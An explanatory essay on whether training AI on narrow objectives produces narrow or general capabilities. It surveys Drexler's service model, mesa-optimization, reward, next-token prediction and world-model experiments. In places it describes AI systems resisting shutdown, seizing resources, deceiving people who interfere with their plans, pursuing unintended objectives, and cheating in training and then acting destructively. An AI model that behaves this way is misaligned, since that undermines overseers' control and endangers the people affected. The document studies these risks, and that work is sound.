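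Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Because the goal is an input, the same process can serve many goals. He calls this property retargetability and argues that even a system with one fixed task can benefit from it. For example, a route planner can split the trip from Los Angeles to Seattle into a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and others onward from there. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can be reused for each of these smaller problems, which a procedure built only for Los Angeles to Seattle can't do.

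A task that looks like a single situation from outside may contain hundreds of different subproblems, and these may provide the variety that favors search in the toy model. A service that designs only one type of circuit may still have to allocate space, schedule tests, diagnose faults and compare suppliers.

Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are often specialized. Wentworth gives two reasons why this need not make the whole system specialized. First, a system can generate heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the solution is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it choose which corridor to try first. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the movies. Heuristics learned for one goal may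 therefore be useful for many others in the same environment.

Wentworth combines this with the compression argument. If training favors compact systems and the system meets a wide variety of problems, a few general components should beat many specialized ones. If developers have kept an AI service's problems few and similar, the service does not meet the second condition, and Wentworth's conclusion does not extend to it unless its subproblems are varied.

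In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov partly conceded, saying that the existence of general ways to produce heuristics was a strong argument for expecting internal search, despite the computation it requires. He still rejected the claim that training favors compact programs, and he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to networks that can feed their results back into themselves. The transformer networks behind language models did not do this within a single pass. This last objection is weaker for current language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because they can build on their own intermediate results.

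Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before choosing one, so a human expert who considers a few dozen possibilities hardly qualifies. Wentworth treats that expert as a central example. *Searching for Search*, an essay from later in 2022, concedes that researchers do not have a clear idea of what search is or of which algorithms neural networks learn. Wentworth's broader definition makes it more plausible that training selects for search, but it also makes the presence of search weaker evidence that a system steers everything toward a single objective, since a retargetable process can take a different goal each time.

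### Why the learned objective may differ

A system that searches needs a standard for ranking its options, and training does not set that standard directly. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relationship as one choice inside another:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[training objective(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[learned objective(π | θ)]

In the lower line, a learned optimizer with parameters θ chooses the policy π_θ that does best by its learned objective. In the upper line, training chooses the parameters whose policy does best by the training objective. The learned objective affects the upper line only through the policy it leads to, so two learned objectives that produce the same behavior in training earn the same score. The formula assumes that the learned optimizer pursues its objective perfectly, which no real system would do.

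The simplest case is the maze agent trained only on red doors. If it passes a blue door to reach a red object in a new maze, its ability has carried over, but it is pursuing an objective its developers did not intend.

Training may fail to select between two objectives even when the data distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward that depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the data are enough to tell that the reward comes from the light. But an agent that aims to press the button and one that aims to produce light press it equally often, so training that selects on behavior alone will not favor either.

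Training might also favor the wrong objective over the right one, because working out how each action affects a distant result takes more computation than pursuing a simpler stand-in, or proxy. If a child cared only about having descendants, it would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that feels pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. A penalty on running time could therefore make learned optimizers rarer and also make any that do arise more likely to pursue proxies.

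A system trained on a bounded score can still learn to aim for something else. Suppose a cleaning robot is scored on how clean one floor is after an hour, and it comes to aim for dust in its vacuum cleaner. On ordinary floors, collecting dust also makes the floor cleaner. In a home with potted plants, the robot might collect more by vacuuming up the soil. Drexler would have developers penalize such side effects, and a penalty would work if plants had been present in training. If there were none, the penalty would not have affected which robot training selected.

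Hubinger and colleagues reason that many more unintended objectives than intended ones fit the training data, so most learned optimizers that do well in training would have an unintended objective. Counting objectives isn't enough to establish this, because gradient descent doesn't pick among them at random and may reach some concepts much more easily than others. In later experiments, agents have learned wrong goals of roughly this kind, so this can happen, but how often it does depends on the training data and the system.

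### Hard problems and goal pursuit

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more broadly that training AI systems to solve sufficiently hard problems will tend to make them pursue goals. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the supplement, they explain that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. This definition concerns behavior, so it requires neither feelings nor the explicit internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

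*The Road to Wanting*, also from the supplement, compares a driver who memorizes a sequence of turns with one who learns a street map and can plot a route between any two points on it. If a road is blocked, only the second driver can find a way around. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that systems that have to succeed in a changing world similarly benefit from learning how the world works, predicting the results of actions, and searching for actions that produce the outcomes they need.

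They also describe how such machinery could develop gradually. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported on a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow and then comes out for the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he could repeat this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped repeating the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what happened in the wasp's brain, but they argue that a little flexibility helps an animal long before it has anything like human planning. If the same is true of neural networks, gradient descent could build a planner out of small improvements, which would reduce the initial overhead that outweighed the benefits of search in the modified toy model.

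*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies the argument to medical research. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might need only a simple drug discovery, which an AI with good intuitions about drugs could perhaps make. Yudkowsky and Soares think a cure for aging would almost certainly require a system that decides what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and keeps going when they fail. They see an early sign of such persistence in OpenAI's o1. During a hacking exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, and the model found another way to get the hidden text. They say OpenAI had trained o1 to solve general puzzles rather than to hack. The incident is good evidence that persistence can carry over from one kind of task to another, but much weaker evidence about unintended objectives, since o1 was pursuing the result that the exercise called for.

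Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for unintended objectives mainly on human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, and produced people who want good meals and attractive partners. Those desires served reproduction well until people invented birth control. A drive can therefore improve performance on a task without matching the task's objective. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they add that gradient descent tends to build in whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away. They suggest that chatbots flatter their users partly because training often rewarded flattery.

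Soares made the central claim two years earlier in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He argued that long real-world projects keep running into surprises, so a system that completes them must be good at returning to its target after each one. He regards this ability and goal pursuit as nearly the same thing. The target need not be the one developers trained for or asked for. A system that is good at removing obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

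The main objection came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. A system that can answer "which action would best achieve X?" may answer the same question about Y just as readily. If it pursues X only because someone asked it to, its users can change what it pursues by changing the request. Christiano argued that the case for danger requires goals that people can't control this way, and that Soares's definition of wanting doesn't distinguish these from goals they can. Soares had argued elsewhere that something has to keep reasoning as a research project's results arrive, because nobody can write out a long plan in advance. Such a plan would need a separate branch for every possible experimental result. His critics replied that people could ask the system for the next good action each time.

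Drexler proposes dividing a large project into bounded assignments and giving each to a different service. Soares's argument applies most clearly to whatever keeps the whole project on course, and much less to a service that receives a single experimental result and returns a single recommendation.

A system can pursue a goal strongly and still stay within narrow limits. Soares grants that a chess program shows some wanting in his sense, because it steers the game toward checkmate however its opponent plays. One commenter on his essay noted that the program does nothing to stop an opponent turning over the board. It plans many moves ahead without representing the table, the room or the person playing against it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such limits to disappear as companies train AI systems on problems where obstacles can come from anywhere, such as those in a laboratory or a business.

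## Positions between the two

Some researchers accept that training an AI system on a task constrains it, but think it could still develop general machinery or unintended aims. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is one of them. He summarized Drexler's 2019 report, then discussed their differences with Drexler by email and published excerpts.

### Shah and Drexler on integrated systems

Shah separated the question of whether advanced AI will consist of modular services with visible connections or of opaque, tightly integrated systems from the question of whether an opaque, integrated system would pursue long-term goals. Answering the first does not settle the second. For example, a single network that translates spoken French into spoken English may have no readable intermediate steps, but its task still ends once it has translated the sentence.

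Shah and Drexler disagreed mainly about integration. Shah claimed that for any particular task, given enough computing, data and model capacity, one network trained end to end, from raw input to final output, outperforms a structured collection of parts. A modular translator might have one component that analyzes grammar and another that chooses words. This structure helps when data are scarce, because the system doesn't have to discover grammar for itself. With enough data, it becomes a restriction, because each component passes on only what its designers thought the next would need.

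Shah thought harder tasks have higher thresholds. He expected structured systems to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, then integrated systems to take over those tasks as structured systems moved on to harder ones. He thought this would continue until AI was a little past human level. His claim covers only performance on the training distribution, and he agreed with Drexler that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

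Drexler replied that a broad set of abilities involves many different paths from input to output, so developers cannot train all of it "end to end" as one task. He expected few direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and thought this was due to the tasks themselves. Where links do matter, services can exchange learned numerical codes instead of words, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. He suspected that a single general agent seems simpler only because people imagine its mechanisms as hidden from view.

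Shah thought the links look sparse because human minds are limited, but he admitted he didn't know how to argue this further. He also pointed out that integration reduces safety. Drexler's argument from missing information depends on knowing what each service receives, which is hard to check when services exchange codes that people can't read. This part of his safety case is therefore weaker if his services gain a lot from closer integration.

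One reader of the exchange suggested training one network to play Super Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Strong connections would favor Shah's view, and weak ones Drexler's.

Large language models have since provided evidence for both Shah's and Drexler's views. Barnett noted in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that large general models were absent from the 2019 report, and these models are much closer to what Shah expected. But developers also build modular systems around them. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a Stanford research system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni has the division of labor that Drexler predicted, but an opaque general model coordinates it.

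### Bounded services and unbounded plans

Shah and Drexler were closer on goals. Shah agreed that the task-focused optimization of current machine learning strongly constrains behavior. He thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialize in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. But he said people seem capable of another sort of optimization, which lets them quickly perform well in a new field. He did not understand this ability well, and suspected that the classic fears about general agents were really about it. He would also still worry about learned optimizers, and didn't know what Drexler thought of this.

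About two years later, Shah reviewed his own summary and put the objection more strongly. Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, because a system must learn about a domain before it can act in it. Shah valued this distinction but did not think it meant that people would notice the learning. He argued that a system could plan to take over the world, read textbooks on the subjects the plan required, and act once it was confident of success, instead of learning by repeatedly trying and failing. It could do all this without further training. Shah added that the report, in effect, did not engage with mesa-optimization. That is a fair criticism of the argument, although Hubinger and colleagues published their paper five months after Drexler's report.

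Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether bounded parts keep a whole system bounded. Shah had suggested dividing a long project between a service that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and another that carries out the next step. Since both tasks are bounded, he expected the combination not to seek resources or try to preserve itself. Dai asked what would stop a planner given an hour to work on a cure for cancer from returning a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. People could inspect such a plan and reject it, but Dai imagined someone in a hurry removing the inspection and optimizing the planner to write its plans for machines.

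Shah conceded the point. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, even if the service that wrote it had no lasting goals. He still thought this would be easier to deal with, partly because people could inspect the plan first, and he could imagine such precautions becoming standard practice. But a time limit on the planner's work does not limit how far into the future its plan reaches, unless the score also penalizes plans with unwanted effects.

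### Ngo's dilemma

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is Drexler's name for a collection of services that can together perform any task. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that Drexler's approach faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine in large numbers into something that can compete with a unified agent.

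Ngo argues against weak services because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how separate services would jointly understand a high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would work with one that wrote about it. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that can also pick up new tasks without retraining.

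Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, but he did not object to modules themselves. Without that requirement, he noted, each lobe of the human brain would count as a "service", and the combination could be dangerous in all the usual ways.

The case against powerful services concerns the overseer that combines other services to perform arbitrary tasks. It needs a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it is goal-oriented, it can use those services to pursue its own goals. Ngo expected companies to remove people from decisions once they no longer contribute, and perhaps to give the resulting system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more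 relevant than other threats.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by dividing the overseer into bounded services too. In that case, Ngo wrote, their disagreement is about how well such a divided overseer could compete. Shah, replying to Ngo, accepted that this was the crux. He added that a service can have broad understanding, as Drexler's translator does, and that an overseer becomes dangerous only if it has long-term goals.

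Drexler's later essays suggest a somewhat different answer. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that a coordinator needs to know what to ask for but does not need encyclopedic knowledge. Developers could filter its training data and then give it selective access to outside services. By November 2025, Drexler was relying on limits to authority and resources rather than limits to capability, thereby largely accepting Ngo's claim that competitive systems need powerful components. Safety then depends on whether those limits hold and on what the components would do if the limits failed, and strong optimization for a narrow task does not settle either question.

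Ngo also asked what would happen if a service realized that it could do its bounded task better by seizing extra resources. Shah said that a service that rationally pursued its objective would seize them. He hoped that no service would find a way to seize and use large resources in the time it had. That hope is reasonable for a system translating one sentence, but much less reassuring for one that manages a business for a year.

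### Reward without a reward-seeker

Ngo's overseer is dangerous if it has goals of its own, so it matters how training produces goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training a system with rewards usually doesn't make it pursue reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

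The update rule in REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms his argument covers, shows what he means:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a network with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that sets the step size. R only scales the change to the parameters, so the network doesn't have to receive R as an input or represent it internally.

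Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing the sight of the trash and the movements needed to pick it up, so each press updates the network in a way that strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but Turner sees no reason why this knowledge alone would make it want to press the button. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to tidy less.

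One objection is that training selects systems that earn high rewards, and a system that wants reward should earn the most. Turner replies that training selects equally for systems that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. In the mazes where every door was red, for example, an agent that wanted reward would have scored no higher than the agents that headed for doors or for red things. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he also cites human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who want genetic fitness.

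Turner allows that systems may acquire weaker, secondary desires for reward. In 2023 he also limited his argument to algorithms like REINFORCE that adjust behavior directly. Critics object that a capable system that plans by comparing the predicted rewards of different outcomes would aim for reward, and more accurately as it improved. Language models raise another difficulty because they learn about rewards and tests from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not appreciated this when he wrote the essay, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular model seeks reward.

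Drexler holds a similar view of reward, writing that rewards are parameter updates that "don't sum to utilities", meaning that their total does not measure what the system values. This view undermines the assumption that an AI system will want its reward signal, but it also makes a bounded reward less reassuring. If a system does not adopt the reward as its goal, it may not adopt the reward's limits either. A robot rewarded for one hour of tidying could come to value a tidy building at any hour. The view also complicates Hubinger and colleagues' question of which objective a learned optimizer has. If training strengthens many separate responses, each active in different situations, there may be no single objective to find.

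### Amodei on single goals

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticizes the assumption that an AI system pursues a single goal. He rejects the view that AI systems can't become dangerous on their own because developers train them to follow instructions. He also rejects the opposite view, that training powerful systems on many varied tasks will inevitably teach them to seek power because power is useful for nearly all of those tasks.

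Amodei thinks the argument for inevitability wrongly assumes that a model must pursue one coherent, narrow goal and choose every action for its consequences. He says Anthropic's research has found that models are far more psychologically complex. They first train on an enormous amount of human writing, from which they absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. Later training mostly selects among these personas, but it can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it does not have to work out every step from the desired result.

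One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a training score may tell us little about the resulting system. The company trained a Claude model in environments where it could cheat, but told it not to. After the model cheated, it also began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by changing the instructions to invite cheating. Because new instructions changed the model's wider behavior, the opportunity to score well by cheating could not by itself have determined that behavior. Amodei's explanation, that the model had come to see itself as a bad person, is harder to establish than the change in behavior.

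In a LessWrong forum debate about the essay, a critic argued that an AI system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for the hardest work, or that somebody else could build a stronger system that did seek power. A participant who defended Amodei later imagined two programming agents. One looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and notices that taking over the world would help. The other has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can understand the argument for taking over the world, but the argument does not lead it to act. The defender thought current language models were mostly like the second agent, but granted that some human achievements, such as landing on the moon, require the first kind of reasoning.

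The critic's position is close to Soares's argument about long projects, and the behavior of current models can't fully rebut it. Having many motives doesn't make a system safe either, because money and computing power could still be useful for most of a hundred different aims.

Amodei has a more moderate version of this worry. Training produces many strange behaviors for many reasons, and he expects some to be persistent and some to be destructive. Models become more coherent over time as they become capable of longer tasks. A model might seek power because it picked up a power-hungry character from fiction, without calculating that power would help with its task. Drexler's penalties on size and computing would do little to prevent this if the task required knowledge of human writing and the character came with that knowledge.

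### The questions that divide them

If narrow objectives yield only narrow capabilities, developers can divide difficult work among services that can each do little else, and Ngo's dilemma is much weaker. But if even a simple, bounded score produces broad abilities, safety has to come from what the system pursues or what people allow it to do.

Another question is whether training penalizes machinery that the task does not use. Drexler's argument depends on a penalty large enough to remove unused abilities. Shah's integrated systems could retain such abilities if the penalty on them were small, or if they shared machinery with useful ones. A penalty on computation might also suppress internal search but leave broad knowledge and learned habits in place.

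The remaining question is whether the training objective determines what a system does and pursues. Hubinger and colleagues argue that several learned objectives can earn the same score, and Turner and Amodei doubt that a system must have a single objective. If they are right, developers could optimize a translator almost perfectly for a bounded task and still not know how it would behave outside its training distribution.

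## Next-token prediction: a narrow objective that produced general capabilities

Large language models are the biggest test so far of whether a narrow objective yields narrow capabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, developers have them predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The score is very simple and doesn't measure performance on any task a user would want done. Yet pretraining produced models that could translate, write basic code and solve logic puzzles before developers trained them further with human feedback and reinforcement learning.

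### What the score rewards

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is

loss = −log₂ p(the token that comes next)

Training lowers the average of this loss over the text, which is called the cross-entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave a probability of one quarter, and zero if it gave a probability of 1.

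Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses a detective story to explain why this score rewards understanding. In *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann recount his argument that predicting the solution accurately takes some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the story, and that a stock guess such as the butler is not enough.

Suppose the last chapter of a mystery novel contains the words "the murderer was", and the next token is one of ten names. A model that has no information favoring any suspect gives each name a probability of 10%, for a loss of 3.32 bits. A model that uses the clues to give the right name a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. Using the clues reduces the loss on this one token by about 3.2 bits.

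The score favors models whose confidence matches their accuracy. If the second model assigns 90% to one name, spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining nine, and is right nine times in ten, its loss is 6.5 bits on each mistake and 0.79 bits on average. If it assigned 99.9% to its top choice but was still right nine times in ten, its average loss would rise to 1.3 bits.

But such tokens are rare. If one token in 100,000 depends on solving a mystery, the average gain is about 0.00003 bits per token. For a model with a total loss of, say, 2.5 bits per token, solving every mystery would reduce the loss by about one part in 80,000. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases reduces it far more, so a small or briefly trained model will learn those, and only very strong optimization will produce a model that can identify the murderer.

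This calculation treats solving mysteries as a separate skill, but keeping track of who knew what, and when, also helps to predict court reports, histories and family letters. If one shared procedure gave the same small gain on each of a thousand kinds of text, the total would be 0.03 bits per token, which training could find much more easily. This is the argument from variety that Hubinger and colleagues made with their toy model, applied to text. Stronger optimization reaches rarer problems, and the largest gains come from machinery that helps with many of them at once.

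### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the shortest encoding of a message depends on how probable the message is. Arithmetic coding comes very close to that limit. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 45%, every message that starts with A lies in a slice 0.45 wide. If the model then gives I a probability of 60%, messages that start with AI lie in a slice 0.27 wide. Any number inside the final slice identifies the message, and writing one down takes roughly −log₂ of the slice's width, here 1.9 bits. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps to recover the message. The compressed file's length is therefore almost exactly the model's total cross-entropy loss, so training that lowers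 the loss also shrinks the file.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to test how far language models' abilities extended beyond text. They tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, and small networks that they trained on Wikipedia alone. Each system compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia, a gigabyte of small grayscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the model's own size.

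| System | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-only network, 800,000 parameters | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 |
| Wikipedia-only network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Best specialized format (PNG for images, FLAC for speech) | – | 58.5 | 30.3 |

The paper's abstract reports even better results for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. In both sets of results, a model trained to predict text beat formats that engineers had designed for images and sound.

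The small networks had the same objective as Chinchilla, but they made images and speech larger when compressing them, because they assigned high probability only to data resembling Wikipedia. From 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters, they improved on Wikipedia and got worse on images and speech. Drexler would predict this pattern for strong optimization on narrow data. However, it appears over only one increase in size, and a network with 200,000 parameters had done worse than the 800,000-parameter one on all three kinds of data. Chinchilla had both broader data and more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest small network, so the experiment can't separate the effects of data and size on its generality.

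Models that compress text better also tend to perform better on other tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a strong linear relationship between how efficiently models compress text and how well they do on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the same measure to the larger systems that developers build around models.

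Compression can also come without understanding. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both save space, but only Kepler can predict where Venus will be next month. They conclude that understanding produces compression but isn't the same thing. They add that people value understanding they can demonstrate and teach, which pushes human understanding toward a few clear principles. A system trained only to predict doesn't face that pressure, so it may gain great predictive power in a form that nobody can read. That would make it hard to check what a general model has learned.

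A complete account of compression also counts the size of the model. Queloz and Beckmann write the total as

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The detective example shows how the two terms interact. A procedure that saves 0.00003 bits per token saves 30,000 bits over a billion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, that would pay for fewer than 2,000 parameters. Over 10 trillion tokens the same procedure saves 300 million bits, enough to pay for almost 19 million parameters. With enough data, even a score that charges for size will favor elaborate machinery for rare problems.

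Cross-entropy covers only the second term. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, which limits the model's capacity, but the score doesn't penalize using all of it. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so if they are counted, it is a terrible way to compress one gigabyte. Drexler's argument requires an objective that penalizes resource use, which next-token prediction by itself doesn't do.

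Optimization can also make a model less general if it goes too far. A model can predict a fair coin with a loss below 1 bit per toss only by memorizing a particular list of tosses, which doesn't help with the next list. Language also contains some irreducible uncertainty. *Know Your Limits* (2025) includes a proof that training a model to a loss below the uncertainty in its training data makes it generalize worse. So optimization favors general machinery only while there are patterns left to find, after which further optimization on the same text favors memorization.

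### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a web page contains the list "lamp – pmal, table – elbat, chair –". A model that treats every letter as equally likely has a loss of 4.7 bits on each letter of "riahc", or 23.5 bits in all. A model that infers the reversal pattern has almost no loss. It can do this without having seen the list before and without any change to its parameters.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given and use it to predict what comes next. Text is full of lists, tables, forms and conversations that follow their own patterns, many of which appear nowhere else. Training can't store the answers for these in advance, so it can only build a procedure that, when the model runs, picks up patterns from the text so far. Such a procedure lowers the loss on all these kinds of text, so training doesn't need a separate reward for learning.

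Delétang and colleagues explain Chinchilla's success with images this way. They fed it 2,048-byte pieces of data, and its compression generally improved as it got further into a piece, which suggests that it was adapting to the data as it read. This doesn't fit neatly with Drexler's separation between learning a skill and exercising it, because a released model with fixed parameters can still pick up a new skill partway through a document. It loses the skill when the text is gone, unless someone saves the text, and Drexler might well welcome this time limit.

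The score and the data don't fully explain why such procedures work on new problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the gap with a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would expect it to give 0 for 0. But the formula

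x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19

also fits all three observations, and gives 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, and each possible answer for 0 is correct for the same number of those functions. A learner that does better than chance must therefore start with a preference for some functions over others.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner should prefer short programs that can draw on all the information the learner already has. The ideal version, called Solomonoff induction, considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. They cite work in which researchers trained a network only on the output of randomly generated programs, and it learned to approximate this ideal from context. They also point out that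 training data alone can't explain the network's success on unseen inputs, so part of the explanation may be a bias the network had before training.

If they are right, the usual account overstates the role of next-token prediction. This simple objective produced general machinery because developers combined it with varied text and with networks that already favored general solutions. In-context learning is clearly general, since it works on many problems that nobody had in mind during training. It is weaker evidence for a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because a model can work out that a list reverses its words without comparing plans or having an aim.

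### Othello, chess and a map of Manhattan

Researchers use board games to study whether prediction produces a model of the world, because they know exactly what the world of a game contains. An often-repeated claim is that a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello learned a better model of the board than one trained to play well. If true, this would support the view that training a system to succeed makes it narrower than training it to predict.

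In the original experiment, reported in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a network to predict the next move in a game record. Neither version received a reward for winning. They differed in their training data. One learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and the other from about 112,000 championship games, so the random version also had almost 180 times as many games.

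The networks received only lists of moves as input. To test whether they still represented the board internally, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, about 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, and about 25% for an untrained network. The random-game network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network.

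Memorization can't explain these results. Li and colleagues trained a new network on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that included that opening. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal moves. They also altered the network's internal record of a single disc and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, so the network was using its record of the board, at least in these tests. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that seven different language models also learned the layout of the board.

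A model might learn the board better from random games because every legal move in them is equally likely. To predict moves well, it has to distinguish exactly which moves are legal, and that depends on the color of discs all over the board. In expert games, many legal moves are so bad that they almost never occur, so the model can treat them much like illegal ones. But the difference in the number of games could also explain much of the gap.

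Chess experiments suggest that the amount of training data matters a lot. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 networks trained on chess games by having each play against a program that tried to lure it into an illegal move. More data reliably helped. One network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these contests. Another, trained on 16 million games between people, did so in only about 38%, the reverse of the Othello result. But when the contests began with 30 random moves by each player, the second network's failure rate rose to 86%. It had looked reliable partly because it tended to steer games back to familiar positions. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out that human games cover only a small part of legal chess, so a network can do well on them by relying on common openings and typical positions.

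Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their networks, the board that a probe could read barely influenced the next move. So a network can contain information about the board without using it, and a successful probe doesn't show whether prediction depends on a model of the world.

A nearly perfect score for predicting legal moves doesn't show whether a model keeps track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A column stops being legal only when it is full, so a predictor that ignores the board and gives each column the same probability will offer only legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

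Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was possible, and their routes were usually the shortest. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that could not exist and flyovers where Manhattan has none. The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network would have to match the true rules if it predicted exactly which continuations were legal in every situation. In practice, networks make some errors, and a network that makes very few can still differ greatly from the true rules.

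At the opposite extreme, a chess endgame table allows perfect performance on a bounded task with no generality. It lists every position with a small number of pieces, up to seven in the largest complete tables, together with the result of perfect play. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays those positions perfectly. But the table contains no concept of an attack or a threat, and it is useless for any other game or for chess positions with more pieces than it covers.

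But someone had to compute the endgame table, using a program that encoded the rules of chess, and the largest tables take up many terabytes. Storing answers works when the situations are few enough to list and storage is cheap. It fails for text because almost every paragraph is new. The endgame table gives some support to Drexler's claim about narrow services, but it provides little evidence about services that have to handle whatever people write.

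### Is prediction a bounded task?

Pretraining is bounded under the definition Drexler's argument uses. The score for a token depends only on the probability the model gave it. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't raise its score by making later text easier to predict or by gaining influence over anyone. In this respect, pretraining is even more tightly bounded than a translation service, which gives its output to someone.

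In his 2023 review, Drexler similarly observed that systems can learn a great deal "without striving and acting", since pretraining involves neither. He described the large models as a very broad form of learning from pooled experience, so on his account their generality comes from the data. He also reported that GPT-4, before further training, drifted quickly away from any character it was playing. That is one person's experience with one model, but it fits the idea that prediction alone doesn't give a model a stable aim.

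*Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the pseudonym janus, develops a related view. It compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next without preferring any outcome. A prompt sets up a scene, and the model continues it. The characters in the scene may be clever and ruthless and may want things badly, but the model has no preference about whether they succeed and will just as readily continue a scene in which they fail. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what a pretrained model wants, because the characters are the ones that want things.

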